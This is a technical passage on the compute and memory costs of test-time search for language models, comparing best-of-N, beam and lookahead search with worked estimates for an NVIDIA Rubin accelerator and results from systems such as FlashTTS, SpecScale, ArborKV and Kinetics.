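time = max(FLOPs ÷ peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth).

A computation is compute-bound if it spends longer on arithmetic than on moving data, and memory-bound if moving data takes longer. In *Democratizing Agentic AI with Fast Test-Time Scaling on the Edge*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) used this model to divide a graphics card's memory between a generator and a verifier. The verifier reached 80% of its peak speed with less than 1 GB of cache. The generator needed 5 to 10 times as much because cache space limits how many candidates fit in a batch.

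### The worked example on a current accelerator

NVIDIA's Rubin accelerator can perform 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second and read 22 terabytes per second from memory, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years*. NVIDIA's totals for a data centre with 40,000 of these chips imply that each chip has the same arithmetic rate but reads about 20 terabytes per second. At 22 terabytes per second, the chip can perform about 182 operations in the time it takes to read one byte.

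The 7-billion-parameter generator has 14 GB of weights at two bytes each. Reading them takes 0.64 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.0035 milliseconds, so with a single candidate the arithmetic units are busy about 0.5% of the time. Keeping them fully busy would require a batch of about 800 candidates, because each candidate also has its own cache to read. At 0.15 MB per token, a realistic size for such a model, the cache averages 60 MB over a 600-token solution. Without the caches, 182 candidates would be enough.

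For a 13,800-token AIME solution, the cache averages about 1 GB. Reading it takes over ten times as long as the candidate's arithmetic, so increasing the batch size cannot keep the arithmetic units busy.

The next table gives the estimated time for each search with 16 candidates, a 7-billion-parameter verifier and 12 steps of exactly 50 tokens. The estimates are for a chip running at its peak rates, with no caches shared between candidates. "Tokens in sequence" are those the generator has to write one after another.

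| Method | TFLOPs | Tokens in sequence | Generation, ms | Scoring, ms | Total, ms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One solution, no verifier | 9.8 | 600 | 383 | – | 383 |
| Best-of-16 | 292.6 | 600 | 408 | 39 | 447 |
| Beam search, verifier reads tokens once | 292.6 | 600 | 408 | 39 | 447 |
| Beam search, verifier rereads prefixes | 1,278.2 | 600 | 408 | 286 | 694 |
| Lookahead (k = 3), verifier reads tokens once | 964.6 | 2,100 | 1,428 | 123 | 1,551 |
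| Lookahead (k = 3), verifier rereads prefixes | 1,950.2 | 2,100 | 1,428 | 370 | 1,798 |

Writing 16 solutions takes only 6% longer than writing one. *EdgeReasoning* (2025) reports more generally that parallel sampling multiplies computation without a proportional increase in delay when the hardware has spare capacity. In best-of-16, scoring uses more FLOPs than generation but takes a tenth of the time. Beam search with a verifier that rereads every prefix therefore uses 4.4 times as many FLOPs as best-of-16 but takes only 1.6 times as long.

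FLOPs can understate how long lookahead search takes. With a verifier that rereads prefixes, lookahead uses 1.5 times as many FLOPs as beam search but takes 2.6 times as long, because the generator must generate each rollout token by token before the verifier can score it. Adding candidates causes much less delay than searching deeper. Beam search with 52 candidates and a verifier that reads each token once uses about as many FLOPs as lookahead with 16, but would take 594 milliseconds instead of 1,551.

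### Waiting for the slowest candidate

Because steps vary in length, beam search waits for the longest step at every iteration, while best-of-N waits only once, for the longest solution. Suppose step lengths are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 50 tokens and a standard deviation of 20. The longest of 16 steps then averages about 85 tokens, so 12 iterations take as long as writing 1,025 tokens in sequence. The longest of 16 complete 12-step solutions averages only 723 tokens, because long and short steps partly cancel out within a solution. Beam search would therefore spend 42% longer on generation with the same FLOPs. Lookahead search waits for the slowest combination of a candidate and its rollout, so each wait includes up to k more steps.

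Jeong and colleagues measured this waiting time with a 3-billion-parameter generator and a 7-billion-parameter PRM on an NVIDIA A100. They ran one problem at a time with four or eight candidates. The median share of total time spent waiting ranged from about 20% to 55% across GSM8K, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, and was higher on harder benchmarks.

As shorter candidates finish, the batch shrinks and the hardware becomes less efficient. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reward Barrier*, found that a tree search such as REBASE can start out compute-bound and become memory-bound for this reason. Monte Carlo tree search is slower still because each round depends on the previous round's scores. It may need hundreds of sequential steps, often with little other work to run in parallel.

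### Using the idle time

Serving software can reduce the waiting through speculative execution, which means continuing finished candidates before the search selects which ones to keep. FlashTTS, built by Chen, Liang and colleagues, combines this with better use of memory. On a consumer graphics card handling one problem at a time, it reduced beam search's completion time by 38% to 68% on average compared with a standard implementation. Zhong and colleagues report speed-ups of 1.2 to 3 times across several tree searches, although their system also stops some searches early.

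Speculation works less well on a busy server, where there is little idle time to fill. Jeong and colleagues found that, with a beam search of four candidates, speculation raised the average number in progress per problem from about three to six. It also made two to three times as many calls to the PRM. With more than eight problems running at once, each token took longer than without speculation.

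SpecScale drops a candidate as soon as its score is too low for selection and groups scoring requests into larger batches. In its developers' tests, the process reward models reached nearly their full speed at about 2,048 tokens per batch. On MATH-500 with eight candidates, SpecScale generated tokens 1.51 times as fast as plain beam search with a 3-billion-parameter generator and 1.43 times as fast with a 7-billion-parameter one.

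SpecScale also saves FLOPs by merging candidates while their text is identical. Candidates that continue the same prefix often begin with the same words, and 25% to 50% of generated tokens were shared by several candidates. The usual FLOP formulas count these tokens separately for each candidate. Merging them increased speed by 10% for the smaller generator and 22% for the larger one. Jeong and colleagues explain that the smaller model already left arithmetic units idle, so removing arithmetic helped it less.

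Their measurements also confirm that scoring takes less time per FLOP than generation. In plain beam search with a 7-billion-parameter generator and a PRM of the same size, generation took 2.3 times as long as scoring, even though scoring needs about as many FLOPs or more.

Chen and colleagues, who developed VG-Search, profiled a 1.5-billion-parameter generator with an 8-billion-parameter PRM. Verification added noticeably to the running time, and scoring less often reduced the time for both models. They conclude that their FLOP formula is a reliable proxy for running time.

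That is unlikely to hold for small batches. In the worked example, scoring every third step halves the generator's FLOPs, but the generator still has to write 600 tokens in sequence. On the Rubin chip, the generator's time would fall only from 408 to 395 milliseconds. With 256 candidates, it would fall by only about a quarter. Real searches would save somewhat more, because selecting less often also means waiting less often for the slowest candidate.

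### How much memory a search needs

Beam search needs less memory because its candidates can share the cache of their common prefix. In the worked example, 16 independent solutions share only the prompt and need a cache for 9,700 tokens by the end. Beam search needs a cache for at most 3,100 tokens, which covers the prompt, four kept prefixes and 16 new steps. The difference matters more on AIME, where 16 independent solutions of 13,800 tokens each would need about 33 GB of cache and four prefixes of that length would need about 8 GB.

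A search that can return to earlier branches has to keep their caches or rebuild them later. *ArborKV* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) saves memory by removing parts of the cache for branches that the search is unlikely to revisit soon. If the search does return to one, the model processes that branch's text again, which uses extra FLOPs.

They tested this on a 24 GB graphics card, with budgets of a half and a quarter of the full cache. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent, followed by the average seconds per problem:

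| Generator | Benchmark | Full cache | Half | Quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 79.8 / 190.6 | 75.8 / 51.2 | 64.8 / 61.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME | 28.3 / 145.1 | 27.2 / 59.7 | 24.3 / 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 81.2 / 125.0 | 77.6 / 61.2 | 67.4 / 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME | 35.6 / 95.6 | 33.8 / 43.9 | 26.1 / 44.3 |

Halving the cache lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by about four points and cut the time by at least half. Keeping only a quarter of the cache lowered accuracy by 14 to 15 points, which contradicts the paper's claim that memory can be reduced roughly fourfold with almost no loss of accuracy.

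The memory figures are doubtful. For Llama on MATH-500, the reported peak memory fell from 23.5 GiB to 12.3 GiB and then 5.9 GiB. The model's weights take up about 15 GiB, so the lowest figure cannot include them. But if the highest figure excludes them, the total would not fit on the card.

In a separate test, the full cache ran out of memory when the search expanded 256 branches. ArborKV completed that search, but its 78.4% accuracy was below the 80.5% that the full cache reached with 128 expansions.

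### How memory changes the best model size

In *Kinetics*, Sadhukhan and colleagues argue that FLOP counts make small models look more efficient than they are. They combine arithmetic and memory traffic in a single measure:

equivalent FLOPs = FLOPs + I × cache data read,

where I is the number of operations the accelerator can perform in the time it takes to read one unit of data. They ignore the time needed to read the weights, because a busy cloud service can spread it over a large batch. For long solutions, the cache term grows with the square of the length, since each new token requires reading the cache of all earlier ones.

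Small models have large caches for their size. Qwen3-0.6B has 1.2 GB of weights but needs 3.5 GB of cache for 32,000 tokens. Qwen3-32B has more than 50 times as many parameters but needs only 8 GB of cache for the same number of tokens. On average, doubling the size of a Qwen3 model increases its cache by 18%.

A small model can write much less extra text for the same compute cost when memory traffic is counted as well as FLOPs. Generating 8,000 tokens with a 14-billion-parameter model takes roughly as many FLOPs as generating 24,000 with a 4-billion-parameter one. But if reading the cache accounts for most of the cost, the smaller model can write only about 9,000. Its cache per token is smaller by a factor of about 1.35, and because the total data read grows with the square of the length, it can write only √1.35 times as many tokens.

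On AIME 2024, a 14-billion-parameter model with fewer samples was more efficient than repeated sampling from smaller models when memory traffic was included, whereas counting only FLOPs favoured the smaller models. Sadhukhan and colleagues recommend spending extra resources on a larger model until it reaches that size, and then on more samples or longer reasoning. They estimate that this reduces the resources needed for a given accuracy by up to a factor of three on NVIDIA's B200 accelerator.

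The threshold varies with how much accuracy the next model size adds. It was 7 billion parameters for the DeepSeek-R1 models distilled into Qwen. Going from 14 to 32 billion parameters improved Qwen3 by only about 3% on AIME 2024. The repeated-sampling results also measure coverage, so they leave out the resources needed to run the verifier.

With small batches, memory traffic can favour the small model instead. A 70-billion-parameter model has 140 GB of weights, so it would take about 3.8 seconds to write the example solution on an otherwise idle Rubin chip. Best-of-16 with the 7-billion-parameter generator and verifier would take 0.45 seconds, although it uses three times as many FLOPs. Sadhukhan and colleagues acknowledge that smaller models may be more suitable for local use, where reading the weights can take up most of the time.

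They also expected arithmetic speed to keep growing faster than memory bandwidth, which would strengthen their argument over time. Rubin only partly fits this expectation. According to the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, its bandwidth is about 2.8 times that of the earlier GB200, while its 16-bit arithmetic is only 1.6 times as fast. Its 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic is about 3.5 times as fast, so at those precisions arithmetic speed still grew more than bandwidth.

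Sparse attention, which reads only the most relevant parts of the cache, could make small models competitive again. Sadhukhan and colleagues found that sparse attention with an idealised method for choosing those parts gained up to 60 points on AIME 2024 at low budgets and about 5 at high ones. A practical version matched full attention's accuracy with 8.58 times fewer resources.

### The case for theoretical FLOPs

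Smirnov and colleagues report theoretical FLOPs because other researchers can reproduce them and they do not depend on the hardware. Running time depends on batching, cache reuse, the accelerator and the provider's software. They leave a comparison of running times on a fixed system to future work, though their framework records the time for each request.

In serving experiments, FlashTTS made beam search much faster without changing which candidates the algorithm is meant to select. Speculation made the same search faster or slower depending on how many problems the server was handling. A ranking of search methods by running time could therefore change if the software is updated or the server gets busier.

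FLOPs track machine time most closely on a busy server with short solutions, where large batches keep the arithmetic units occupied. On a lightly used machine, the number of tokens generated one after another is a better guide to how long a user waits and, like the FLOP count, doesn't depend on the hardware.
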